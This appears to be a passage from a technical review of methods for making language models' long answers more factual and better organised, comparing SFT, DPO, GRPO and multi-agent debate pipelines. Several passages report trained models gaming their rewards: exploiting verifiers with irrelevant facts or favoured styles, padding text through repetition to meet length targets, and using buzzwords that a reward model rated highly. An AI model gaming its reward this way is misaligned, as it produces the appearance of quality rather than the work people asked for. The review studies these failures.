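When the signal was FActScore, which measures only precision, moving from DPO to GRPO lowered the win rate by 17.6 points. With KLCF's signals, the same move raised it by 22.4 points. Online training seems to amplify whatever the signal rewards, including its faults. The comparison is somewhat confounded because the full KLCF reward includes terms for general quality and length that weren't used to choose the DPO pairs.

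KLCF's high win rates are also hard to interpret, because the grader, GPT-4.1, ranked answers by both factuality and comprehensiveness, so it may have favoured detail. In a separate test, a version of KLCF without the truthfulness score had slightly lower precision on LongFact than its base model (67.2% against 68.5%), but won 95% of comparisons. When the researchers rewarded truthfulness alone, precision rose to 79.3%, but the win rate was only 36.8%. On LongFact, KLCF mainly got the model to state more of what it knew, with little change in precision.

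Preparing the checklists and training the truthfulness model took about 20 hours, but both can be reused for several training runs. Scoring an answer then requires no searches and takes about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for VeriScore when both run in parallel.

### All-or-nothing checking

Rewarding the share of true claims gives a model partial credit for an answer with errors. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward without partial credit, called Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). It is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The verifier reads the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims, and the documents come from web pages saved before training. Together, these two choices made training two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

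An answer scores 0 whether it has one detected error or 20. If only one answer in a group of eight has no detected errors, its advantage is +2.65 after division by the standard deviation, and the other seven each get −0.38. If all eight have detected errors, all their advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. Adding true but unnecessary statements doesn't increase the reward, since an answer cannot score more than 1.

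The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The error rate is the average share of unsupported claims on biographies and WildHalu. The AlpacaEval column shows the length-controlled win rate on general instructions, and the last column averages ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval.

| Training | Error rate (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
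| SFT on the most accurate answers | 60.9 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO on pairs chosen by precision | 53.4 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, general quality grader | 65.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

SFT, DPO and one of the GRPO runs all used VeriScore's verdicts, so comparing them shows the effect of the training method fairly well. GRPO cut the error rate far more than DPO did, but it lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 1.7 for DPO. This matches the KLCF results but differs from those of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, whose precision-only GRPO model had a higher win rate than their DPO model. Training on a general quality grader made answers less accurate than no training.

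Binary RAR had the lowest error rate and kept nearly all of the AlpacaEval score. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6), so the model dropped about three-quarters of its false or unsupported claims.

A reward for having no errors should favour short answers even more strongly than a precision reward does, because every extra claim is another chance to score 0. The penalty for drifting from the reference model has to prevent this. When Chen, Asai and colleagues reduced the penalty from 0.003 to 0.001 in one test, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers. Answering "I don't know" also gets the full reward. On short questions from the PopQA test, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

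Both parts of the design seem to matter. The researchers tried turning VeriScore into a pass/fail score with a 50% threshold, counting only contradicted claims as errors, and having the whole-answer verifier rate answers from 0 to 10. In each case the model learned to exploit the reward, for example by adding facts that were less relevant or adopting a style that the verifier rated highly.

The comparison of general quality may unfairly favour Binary RAR. The researchers say they stopped training if any ability test score fell by more than 10%, but the VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, so they evidently did not apply this rule to it. An earlier checkpoint of the VeriScore model might have kept more of its general quality but had a higher error rate.

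### Rewarding coverage of retrieved documents

The models so far answered from memory. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained models that have web pages to read when they answer. Their method, RioRAG, extracts short facts from each page, merges them into a checklist and rewards an answer for the share *s* of the checklist that it covers. Once the answer's length *l* passes a limit *l*₀, the reward shrinks:

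*r* = *s* × exp(−*k*((*l* − *l*₀)/*τ*)^*m*)

The constants *k*, *τ* and *m* control how fast it shrinks. Only the final answer counts towards the length, so the model can reason at any length.

After training against a live fact-checker, the model's answers on LongFact contained 72.8% of the expected facts, compared with 62.8% after DPO, 63.2% after the best form of SFT and 49.6% when an untrained model read the pages. On a second benchmark, RAGChecker, the hallucination rate was 20.9%, compared with 27.8% after DPO and 22.6% after the better of two SFT methods.

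Removing the length penalty lowered the share of expected facts on LongFact to 56.2%. Answers grew longer, but the reward hardly changed, so the extra text added few facts from the checklist. Replacing the checklist with a score from a 32-billion-parameter grader lowered the share to 54.7%.

Another version of RioRAG was trained with the same reward, but on answers written and scored beforehand, and its answers included only 49.3% of the expected facts. This is one of the few direct comparisons of offline and online training with the same reward. It probably overstates how much offline training hurts performance, since the DPO model, which uses a method designed for prepared answers, did much better.

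Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not cover style, coherence or readability.

### Teaching the model which of its claims to trust

All these rewards are based on the finished answer. *Only Say What You Know* instead trains a reasoning model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build its answer from the reliable ones.

To make the training examples, VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step, and a step is labelled reliable if the share of supported claims is above a cut-off. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, removing or softening whatever depends on unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing new. SFT then trains the model on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers. Smaller models can go through a second stage, in which they write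 their own answers and a larger trained model guides them token by token.

The best cut-off follows from how much errors matter. If a true claim is worth *u* and a false one costs *v*, a model should include a claim when its chance of being true is at least

*v* / (*u* + *v*)

In tests, cut-offs of 0.4 to 0.5 gave the highest F1@K. A cut-off of 0.4 makes sense if a false claim does two-thirds as much harm as a true one does good, and it is close to F1@K's threshold, which is half the current score. A patient reading about drug doses would want a much higher cut-off. It would be 0.9 if a false claim did nine times as much harm as a true one did good.

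The researchers compared their method with VeriScore training (including terms for detail and relevance) and Binary RAR, both of which they reran themselves. The table shows averages over five question sets, in per cent.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: precision | Recall | F1@K | Qwen3-8B: precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
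| GRPO, Binary RAR | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| SFT with reliability labels | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| The same, then guidance from a larger model | – | – | – | 69.7 | 76.8 | 70.6 |

In this test, carefully prepared SFT beat both kinds of online training. Both the labels and the rewritten answers contributed to the result. Removing the labels lowered Llama's F1@K on biographies from 61.1 to 55.7. Switching the labels from unreliable to reliable made answers longer, which shows that the model was using them to decide what to include.

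The Qwen models' answers also became 56% to 63% shorter, while Qwen3-8B's recall fell by only 2.6 points after both stages. Some of the lost text was probably padding or error, but recall does not measure the loss of correct detail beyond *K* supported claims. GPT-5 rewrote the training examples and ran the final checks, which may have favoured the new method.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) combines a similar idea with GRPO. The model lists its claims with a confidence score for each, and the system drops the doubtful ones before composing the answer. One training stage rewards the model for relevance and for making checkable claims that are faithful to its reasoning.

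The reruns in the table are hard to reconcile with the original results. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported that SFT and GRPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's precision by 23 points, but the rerun of their reward barely changed precision (up 0.1 points) and improved only recall. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that Binary RAR cut Qwen3-8B's error rate on biographies from 76.2% to 45.8%, but in the rerun its precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%.

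Differences in set-up explain some of this. The rerun's version of Llama had learned to reason before the measurements began, and its precision started at 62.9% instead of 45.0%. The checkers also differed, and researchers may spend less effort tuning a rival method than their own. But estimates of how much a single method helps differ by more than most of the methods differ from each other, so the ranking of SFT, DPO and online training could depend on who runs the experiment.

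## Which training improves the organisation of long answers?

Several kinds of training raise graders' scores for long texts, but there is little evidence that they improve organisation. Only one of the studies below scores its trained models separately for coherence, and that score barely changed. Reinforcement learning beat SFT in all three studies that compared them, though differences in planning, length or formatting may explain some of its lead.

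### Why order is hard to learn

A paragraph can be good on its own but misplaced relative to other passages, which may be hundreds of words away.

SFT scores one token at a time, and most tokens in an example only continue a sentence that has already begun. The first few tokens of a sentence have the most influence on its topic. If an answer has 500 tokens in 25 sentences, and the first three tokens of each sentence determine its topic, only 15% of the terms in the loss concern what to discuss next. SFT also never trains the model to recover from its own digressions, because the earlier text always comes from the example.

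Ordinary DPO compares whole texts, so it can favour the better organised one. But one preference label for thousands of tokens does not isolate the effect of their order, and neither does GRPO's single advantage for a whole answer.

One way round this is to reward sentence order directly. *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation* (Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2018) trained a reward model on the order of sentences and used it for reinforcement learning. The resulting text was more coherent and less repetitive than text from models trained token by token or rewarded with the usual scores of the time. None of the newer systems below has a reward for order alone.

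### SFT on texts assembled from a plan

In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mainly studied length. Models of the time rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words, even when a user asked for 10,000. To find out why, the researchers trained three versions of GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model, on examples of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words. Their longest answers were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words respectively, so the length of the training examples had limited the length of the answers.

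Existing models could not supply longer examples in one call, so the researchers built a pipeline called AgentWrite:

1. GPT-4o turns the request into a plan with a main point and a word count for each paragraph.
2. GPT-4o writes the paragraphs one at a time, with the request, the plan and all the text so far in its prompt.
3. A program joins the paragraphs together.

For SFT, they combined 6,000 of these texts with 180,000 ordinary examples.

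The plan increased length more than it improved organisation. The researchers tested the pipeline on LongBench-Write, a set of 120 writing tasks. GPT-4o wrote the texts and also scored them for relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. Compared with writing in a single call, AgentWrite raised breadth and depth by 5% but lowered coherence and clarity by 2%. Some of its texts repeated earlier points or kept stopping to summarise. When the pipeline wrote all the paragraphs in parallel, coherence fell by another 6%. A shared plan was evidently not enough to keep the text coherent, and each paragraph also had to take account of the ones before it.

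*LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for the models trained on these texts. The 9-billion-parameter LongWriter model scored 78.6 for matching the requested length, against 51.0 for the standard chat version of GLM-4-9B, but its quality score was lower (82.3 against 85.5). The version based on Llama 3.1 8B improved on both, with quality rising from 70.6 to 82.2. These totals do not show how much of the change was in coherence.

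*Integrating Planning into Single-Turn Long-Form Text Generation* (2024) also uses SFT but includes planning in the training tasks. The model learns to write outlines and key points as well as full articles, then produces an article in a single call.

### Step-by-step preferences with critiques

Ping, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LongDPO*, tried to make the feedback more precise by applying DPO to one stretch of text at a time. They started from LongWriter models and built the training pairs as follows:

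1. The model writes four continuations of the text so far, each up to 2,048 tokens long.
2. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scores each continuation on seven criteria, including accuracy, logical consistency and reading experience.
3. The system rejects any continuation that contradicts facts it has stored from earlier passages.
4. The highest-scoring continuation that remains becomes the better one in a pair, and another, chosen at random, becomes the worse one.
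5. If the better continuation averages 2.5 out of 5 or less, the 70B model writes critiques and the original model uses them to rewrite it.

The DPO loss then treats the question and all the earlier text as the prompt. The two continuations share this prompt, so the label compares only what comes next. This suits organisation better than labelling a whole text, but a step can still be well over 1,000 words long, and the label does not show where in the step a fault is.

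For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with ordinary DPO on pairs of complete texts. On the English part of LongBench-Write, the Llama model's average quality score was 85.1 before training, 85.7 after ordinary DPO and 88.3 after LongDPO. For the Qwen model, the scores were 85.1, 85.1 and 88.5. Most of LongDPO's gain depended on the critiques, since step-by-step training without them reached only 86.3 for Llama and 85.1 for Qwen.

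GPT-4o's scores for texts of more than 4,000 words show which qualities improved.

| Model and training | Coherence | Breadth and depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 84.5 | 59.5 | 87.5 |
| Llama, ordinary DPO | 77.1 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama, LongDPO | 85.4 | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| Qwen, before | 83.3 | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Qwen, ordinary DPO | 83.3 | 85.4 | 81.3 |
| Qwen, LongDPO | 83.3 | 83.3 | 91.7 |

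LongDPO raised coherence by less than one point for Llama and not at all for Qwen. Breadth and depth accounted for about four-fifths of Llama's total gain across the six criteria. Llama's coherence fell under ordinary DPO but not under LongDPO, which is the best argument for the method. Even that fall is uncertain, because the trained models' scores are consistent with averages over only 12 texts, and changing one text's score by one mark on the five-point scale would then move the average by 2.1 points.

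LongGenBench tests structure more directly, by asking for long texts with particular content in particular places. One task is a diary whose author visits a farmers' market every five weeks, starting in week 10. The Llama model included the visit in week 10 but omitted it in week 15. After LongDPO training, it included the visit in both weeks. In the shorter of the benchmark's two settings, the share of such instructions the model followed rose from 9.8% to 16.3% with ordinary DPO and to 18.5% with LongDPO. Roughly two-thirds of LongDPO's improvement came from finishing more of the required sections (69% instead of 46%), and the rest came from putting the right content in finished sections more often.

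Three human annotators also judged LongDPO, but only against the starting models. They assessed consistency in theme, logical flow and facts, and preferred the LongDPO text in 61.7% of comparisons and the starting model's in 21.6%. Any two annotators agreed only about 60% of the time.

### Reinforcement learning on writing scores

Wu, Bai and colleagues dropped example texts altogether. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, in a version without any instruction training, and used three rewards:

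- **Length.** A text gets full marks if its length is within a range that another model considers suitable for the request, and fewer marks the further it falls outside.
- **Writing quality.** A reward model trained on human preferences between texts gives an overall score.
- **Format.** The output must consist of a planning segment followed by the final text, and it loses marks for repetition.

The training program rescales each of the three rewards within its group of answers before averaging them, so that none dominates merely because its numbers are larger.

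The table compares this with SFT on LongWriter's planned texts and ordinary conversations. Arena-Write has 100 real requests. A model grader compares each text with those of six other models and turns the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. The WritingBench column gives the average score out of 10 on task-specific criteria.

| Training | Arena-Write | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 964 | 8.08 |
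| GRPO without planning | 668 | 8.04 |
| GRPO with planning | 1,221 | 8.12 |
| GRPO with planning, after further pretraining | 1,447 | 8.69 |

If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

GRPO with planning scored 257 points higher than SFT, which corresponds to winning about 81% of comparisons. On WritingBench, however, it scored only 0.04 points higher.

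GRPO without planning did much worse than SFT on Arena-Write, so the advantage the researchers report for reinforcement learning depended on the planning segment, which the SFT examples lacked. A fairer test would add plans to those examples. Further pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, widened reinforcement learning's lead over SFT, since it raised the SFT model's rating only from 964 to 971.

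The choice of grader may also have favoured GRPO, because Qwen2.5-72B was both the judge for Arena-Write and the base for the reward model for writing quality. Three human annotators preferred the final model to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, but they did not compare it with the SFT model.

Neither benchmark has a separate score for organisation, but WritingBench has one each for tasks with length and format requirements. Further pretraining raised the length score from 7.4 to 8.5 and the format score from 8.8 to 9.0, so control of length improved more. During training, the length reward sometimes led the model to repeat passages in slightly different words to reach its target, which is a fault of organisation. The model also learned stock openings such as "Early morning..." and inserted impressive-sounding terms that the reward model scored highly.

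Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *Writing-RL*. They started from models already trained with SFT on writing tasks. During reinforcement learning, Qwen-Plus compared each new text with a reference text and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The first reference for each task was about as good as the work of the model being trained. Whenever that model beat a reference, a stronger one replaced it.

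As a control, the researchers gave the same starting models more SFT on the reference texts. The scores below are averages over three writing benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.2 | 82.0 | 84.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 84.1 | 87.3 |

More SFT made almost no difference, although the references included texts from much stronger models. Reinforcement learning helped both models. For Qwen, GRPO gave the same results as PPO, the older algorithm used in the main runs. Using only the best reference for each task from the start lowered Qwen's WritingBench score from 83.7 to 82.5, because the model beat the reference too rarely to learn much.

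These results are more convincing than those on Arena-Write because the benchmarks' graders were different from the training grader. However, WritingBench's grader was also used in selecting the training tasks and ranking the references. On 100 requests, human annotators also chose texts produced after reinforcement learning more often than texts from the best SFT models.

It is less clear that the texts became better organised. On LongBench-Write, where coherence is one of the six criteria, reinforcement learning added only 0.5 points for Qwen and 1.4 for Llama, compared with about 3 to 5 points on the other two benchmarks. Some indirect evidence suggests that the models became better at connecting distant passages. On multiple-choice questions about very long documents, SFT on writing had lowered Qwen's score from 29.6% to 27.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 31.8%. The same happened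 with Llama. But these questions test finding connections in someone else's text, which is a different skill from putting one's own points in a good order.

### Learning to edit outlines

A model that writes from start to finish cannot go back and move a section. In *OUTLINEFORGE*, Bao, He and Yang (2026) avoid this problem by training models to edit an outline. They split scientific articles into sections, subsections and paragraphs, then deleted or altered parts of individual paragraphs. The models learned to propose edits to repair the damage.

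To write a survey article, a trained model starts from an empty outline and makes 200 or 300 edits. A program carries out simple changes, such as moving or deleting a section, and a language model makes those that need new text. Moving a section is a single decision that training can reward or correct, whereas a model writing ordinary text would have to rewrite thousands of tokens to do the same.

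The results do not yet show that this training improves organisation. After 200 edits, a fine-tuned 3.8-billion-parameter Phi model had an F1 score of 0.42, compared with 0.31 for SurveyForge and 0.27 for AutoSurvey, two systems that write the outline in one pass. The F1 score combines precision and recall, apparently for cited references, so shuffling the sections would not change it. Much of the lead may also come from the editing procedure rather than the training. GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning scored 0.35 with the procedure and 0.29 with SurveyForge, and the researchers did not test Phi without fine-tuning.

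GPT-4o also rated the drafts for structural completeness. The citations levelled off within the first 50 to 150 edits, but these ratings kept rising. No people judged the articles. The paper presents the method as reinforcement learning but does not compare it with SFT alone.

### Reinforcement learning and SFT on everyday questions

Most of these experiments concern texts of thousands of words, but Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, studied answers of a few hundred words, including answers to questions from Explain Like I'm Five. They built PrefBERT, a reward model with 150 million parameters that compares an answer with a reference and predicts the score a rater would give the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct either by SFT on the reference answers or by GRPO with one of several rewards.

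GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 based on factuality, relevance, clarity and organisation, conciseness and completeness. Four of the researchers scored the answers to a sample of 150 questions on the same scale without seeing the models' names.

| Training | GPT-4's score | Human score | Words per answer | Answers with Markdown formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 | 29% |
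| SFT | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 | 16% |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 | 22% |
| GRPO, PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 | 81% |
| GRPO, 3-billion-parameter reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 | 67% |

SFT made the answers much worse, but Li, Chang and colleagues partly blame the training examples. Many came from casual Reddit replies, and the trained model copied their vagueness and sometimes answered only "I don't know". The result is therefore weak evidence of how well SFT would work with good examples.

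The last row shows how length can mislead a model grader. The larger reward model favoured long answers, and within 60 training steps the model being trained was writing up to the maximum length. GPT-4 rated the results as highly as PrefBERT's, but the human raters rated them well below the untrained model's.

PrefBERT's answers were only a third longer than the untrained model's, so length is a smaller concern. Formatting is a larger concern because the share of answers with Markdown, the markup for headings and lists, nearly tripled. The raters often said that these answers were easier to read. Headings and lists can reflect good organisation, but they can also hide poor organisation. For example, putting a bullet point before each sentence of the jumbled bread answer would make it look more structured without changing the order. The distinctive formatting may also have let the researchers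 recognise their own model's answers.

The size of the human preference is also uncertain, because raters gave PrefBERT's model 3.5 to 3.6 on each of the three question sets, but its published overall average is 3.36. In 26 cases where raters preferred it to the untrained model, it improved mainly in following instructions and in tone and fluency. Its answers were more cohesive than the untrained model's, which often read like search results stitched together.

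### Does better writing cost accuracy?

None of these experiments split the texts into claims and checked them against evidence, so any effect on factual precision is unknown. Ping and colleagues came closest by having GPT-4o score the texts for accuracy, but it had no sources to check against. After LongDPO, the accuracy scores for the longest texts fell by 2.1 points for Llama and rose by 10.4 for Qwen.

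The researchers also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. On the stricter of its two measures, ordinary DPO lowered Qwen's score from 45.3% to 39.3%, while LongDPO lowered it only to 44.9%. LongDPO raised Llama's score from 38.4% to 40.8%. The method's accuracy criterion and its check for contradictions may have helped, but the researchers did not test either separately.

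Lei and colleagues tested general knowledge with MMLU, another set of multiple-choice questions. SFT on writing had lowered Qwen's score from 71.9% to 69.7%, and after reinforcement learning it was 69.8%. So the reinforcement learning did not erase knowledge, but a model that keeps its knowledge can still invent details when it writes at length.

Wu, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward for writing quality does not cover detailed factual accuracy. This is especially risky when the model is also rewarded for writing thousands of words, because a model that runs out of facts can still earn the length reward by inventing more. In the PrefBERT experiment, factuality was only one part of a single overall score, so a gain in fluency could have hidden a loss of accuracy.

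## How does a debate-and-verification pipeline work, and does it help?

Checking a draft against evidence and revising it can make a long answer more accurate, but researchers disagree about how much the debate itself contributes. *CWF* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) added debate, checking and revision to a system that writes popular science articles, and the share of supported claims rose from 58% to 72%, though readers liked the revised articles slightly less. On short questions, debate has beaten simple voting by only a few percentage points when both used similar amounts of computing.

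### Why voting does not work for essays

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) set out the basic method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of a model answer the same question independently. Each copy then reads the others' answers and writes a new one, and this repeats for a few rounds. For example, a copy that said yeast gives off oxygen may switch to carbon dioxide after reading two correct answers. But if most copies start with the same mistake, the exchange can spread it to the others.

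Majority voting is simpler. The model answers the question several times, and the most common answer wins. If each answer is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, a majority of five answers is right with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

which is 84% when *p* is 70%. But voting requires answers that can match. Two essays on bread will never be identical, so each would get one vote.

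Developers could instead keep only the claims that most of the essays make. If carbon dioxide appears in three of the five essays and oxygen in one, this rule keeps carbon dioxide. But if only one essay mentions that the oven's heat kills the yeast, the rule discards that claim, even though the other four don't contradict it. The result is a list of the most common facts, with no order and no links between them. Agreement between essays can still help to choose the best one, as ACPO does when it builds preference pairs, but choosing an essay doesn't correct its mistakes. A debate-and-verification pipeline avoids these problems by correcting a single draft claim by claim.

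### The Collaborative Writing Framework

Fu and colleagues built their pipeline, the Collaborative Writing Framework, to explain science to children, teenagers and adults. It has six stages:

1. **Outline.** One model call plans the structure and summarises each section.
2. **Draft.** Another expands the summaries into full passages with examples and transitions. Small models fine-tuned for particular subjects and audiences adapt the text to its readers.
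3. **Claim extraction.** A model splits each paragraph into atomic claims and gives each a weight for how much of the paragraph it covers.
4. **Debate.** A leader gives a first verdict on a claim. A supporter looks for evidence and explanations in its favour, and a sceptic looks for weak evidence and exaggeration. The leader then gives a new verdict. This lasts for up to three rounds.
5. **Confidence scoring.** A program turns the arguments and evidence into a score from 0 to 5.
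6. **Revision.** If a claim scores low or the debate exposes an inconsistency, one model call summarises the problems and another rewrites the paragraph.

Each verdict in the debate is one of five numbers: −1 (strong opposition), −0.2, 0, 0.2 or 1 (strong support). If the leader's latest verdict is positive, the sceptic replies first, which guards against hasty acceptance. Otherwise the supporter goes first and looks for evidence the leader may have missed. Each call allows up to four searches. The debate stops early if all three take the same position after a full round.

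The program calculates the confidence score from a graph of the claim, the arguments and the retrieved evidence, rather than by counting votes. Each argument or piece of evidence supports or opposes the item above it. Evidence has a fixed confidence of 5, while arguments and claims start at a neutral 2.5. The program then works upwards from the evidence, adjusting the confidence of each argument and finally of the claim. Agreement among three debaters should therefore produce less confidence when their evidence is weak than when it is strong.

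Suppose a draft for teenagers includes the sentence "Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off oxygen, which makes the dough swell." The false claim might go through the pipeline as follows:

- The extractor produces two claims, "Yeast gives off oxygen as it feeds on sugars" and "Gas from yeast makes dough swell".
- The leader weakly supports the first claim (0.2), so the sceptic replies first. It finds a biology textbook that names carbon dioxide, and opposes the claim (−1).
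- The supporter looks for a way to defend the claim but finds only pages about plants, which do give off oxygen. It also opposes the claim (−1).
- The leader changes its verdict to −1. All three now agree, so the debate ends after one round.
- The claim's confidence falls well below 2.5, which triggers a revision.
- The summary recommends replacing "oxygen" with "carbon dioxide", and the rewriting model makes the change. The second claim passes its own debate, so the rest of the sentence stays.

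Fu and colleagues describe two ways this process fails. If the searches find nothing, a true claim gets a low score, and the revision may weaken or remove it. If misleading evidence convinces all three debaters, the graph shows no disagreement and the error stays in the answer.

### How much more accurate the articles became

The researchers used SAFE, the search-based checker described earlier, to count claims in articles before and after revision. They also tested three simpler checking methods, apparently on the same drafts.

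| Checking method | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision (%) | F1@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 27.0 | 57.8 | 57.7 |
| Retrieved documents only | 40.4 | 23.5 | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| SAFE | 42.1 | 21.4 | 66.3 | 66.0 |
| Standard multi-agent debate | 44.4 | 18.9 | 70.2 | 69.8 |
| Full framework | 45.8 | 17.9 | 71.9 | 71.7 |

The articles contain about 64 claims in every row, so revision replaced unsupported claims with supported ones instead of deleting them. Several of the training methods in earlier sections, by contrast, raised precision largely by making models say less. SAFE, which involves no debate, achieved 60% of the full framework's gain in precision. Standard debate achieved 88%, so the framework's additions, including the confidence graph, contributed at most 1.7 percentage points.

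Much of the improvement may come from using a much stronger model to correct a weaker one. Models built on the very small Qwen2.5-3B wrote the drafts without a search tool, while the debaters used Qwen-3.5-Plus and could search. If the writer were as strong as the debaters, its drafts would have fewer errors to correct, and the debaters might get more of the same facts wrong.

Revision also raised Fu and colleagues' accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 5, by 0.33 points for each of the three audiences (for adults, from 3.93 to 4.26). This is weaker evidence, because the score comes from the same kind of confidence graph that decides what to revise. Their headline figure, a 28.7% improvement in accuracy, compares the finished articles with those of the original Qwen2.5-3B. About a third of that improvement came from checking and revision, and the rest was already present in the framework's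 drafts.

### What each part contributes

The researchers tested the parts of the checker by running it on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and comparing its average confidence in supported and unsupported claims. A larger gap means the checker separates them better.

| Version | Confidence in supported claims | Confidence in unsupported claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checker | 4.21 | 1.33 | 2.88 |
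| No claim splitting | 4.18 | 1.36 | 2.82 |
| No debate | 3.95 | 1.62 | 2.33 |
| No confidence graph | 4.03 | 1.74 | 2.29 |

Debate and the graph mattered about equally, and claim splitting hardly mattered. The gap grew from 2.18 with one round of debate to 2.60 with two and 2.88 with three, then barely changed with four (2.89). If the two tests used the same set-up, one round of debate separated the claims less well than no debate. Replacing the checker's usual model, Qwen-Plus, with GPT-5.5 widened the gap by 0.53, almost as much as debate did.

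These tests use isolated claims, so they do not show how much each part improves a finished article. That also depends on whether the rewriting model makes the right correction.

### Debating the claims of someone else's answer

A debate can also score an answer without revising it. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a "clerk" to split a long answer into claims and a "jury" of three graders to debate each one. The graders have different roles, such as critic, news author and member of the public. They speak in turn for two rounds, and can search the web and see everything said so far. They then decide by majority vote whether the claim is true.

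The researchers compared this system with SAFE and with FIRE, which searches only when its model's confidence is low. The table shows each method's F1 score for identifying false claims, averaged over five datasets of 125 to 631 claims. The debate system here is the simplest version, in which graders decide when to search.

| Method | With GPT-4o-mini | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.64 | 0.69 |
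| FIRE | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| MAD-Fact | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Debate helped the smaller model but gave the larger one no advantage over SAFE. With GPT-4o, this version of MAD-Fact beat SAFE on three datasets and lost by up to 0.10 on two. Both models are old, so these results don't show whether debate would help a current one.

Ning and colleagues also tested the system on two datasets with parts removed. When the graders voted after speaking only once, the F1 score for false claims fell from 0.73 to 0.64 on one dataset and from 0.67 to 0.61 on the other. Removing search had a larger effect, lowering the scores to 0.57 and 0.48. Giving all the graders the same role lowered them by only 0.01.

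In one of the researchers' examples, all three graders at first rejected as misleadingly worded the claim that the MMR and chickenpox vaccines contain live but weakened viruses. In the second round, one grader changed its verdict on the grounds that it had focused on unnecessary details, and the other two followed. A debate that ended at the first consensus would have marked a true claim as false. The researchers tested such a version, and with GPT-4o it did worse overall than the other two, mainly because early mistakes became final. The Collaborative Writing Framework also stops when its debaters agree, so it could make early mistakes final too.

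A jury of three GPT-4o-mini graders was slightly better at identifying false claims than a mixed jury of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku on all four datasets tested. Mixing models might help avoid shared mistakes, but the mixed graders misled each other more often.

Two other systems check single claims and create disagreement in different ways. Tool-MAD gives its debaters different tools for finding evidence, such as a web search or a document collection. DebateCV assigns two debaters to opposite sides of a claim and has a moderator decide. Assigning sides guarantees that someone will challenge the claim, but one debater must argue for a falsehood whenever the claim is clearly true or clearly false, so the result depends heavily on the moderator.

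### Would more votes do as well?

Debate uses many more model calls than a single check, so it can look better just because it uses more compute. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest gains, on 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition maths problems. Of these answers, 58 were right and 137 were wrong. The paper compares judging each answer with a single call to GPT-5.2 against a debate of up to five rounds between five copies of GPT-5.2 with different checking tasks. For example, one copy checked the algebra while another solved the problem independently. The debate system accepted an answer only if at least three copies found evidence that it was right. The table shows averages over three runs.

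| Measure | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of accepted answers that were right) | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Recall (share of right answers accepted) | 52.3% | 63.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Right answers rejected | 27.7 | 21.0 |

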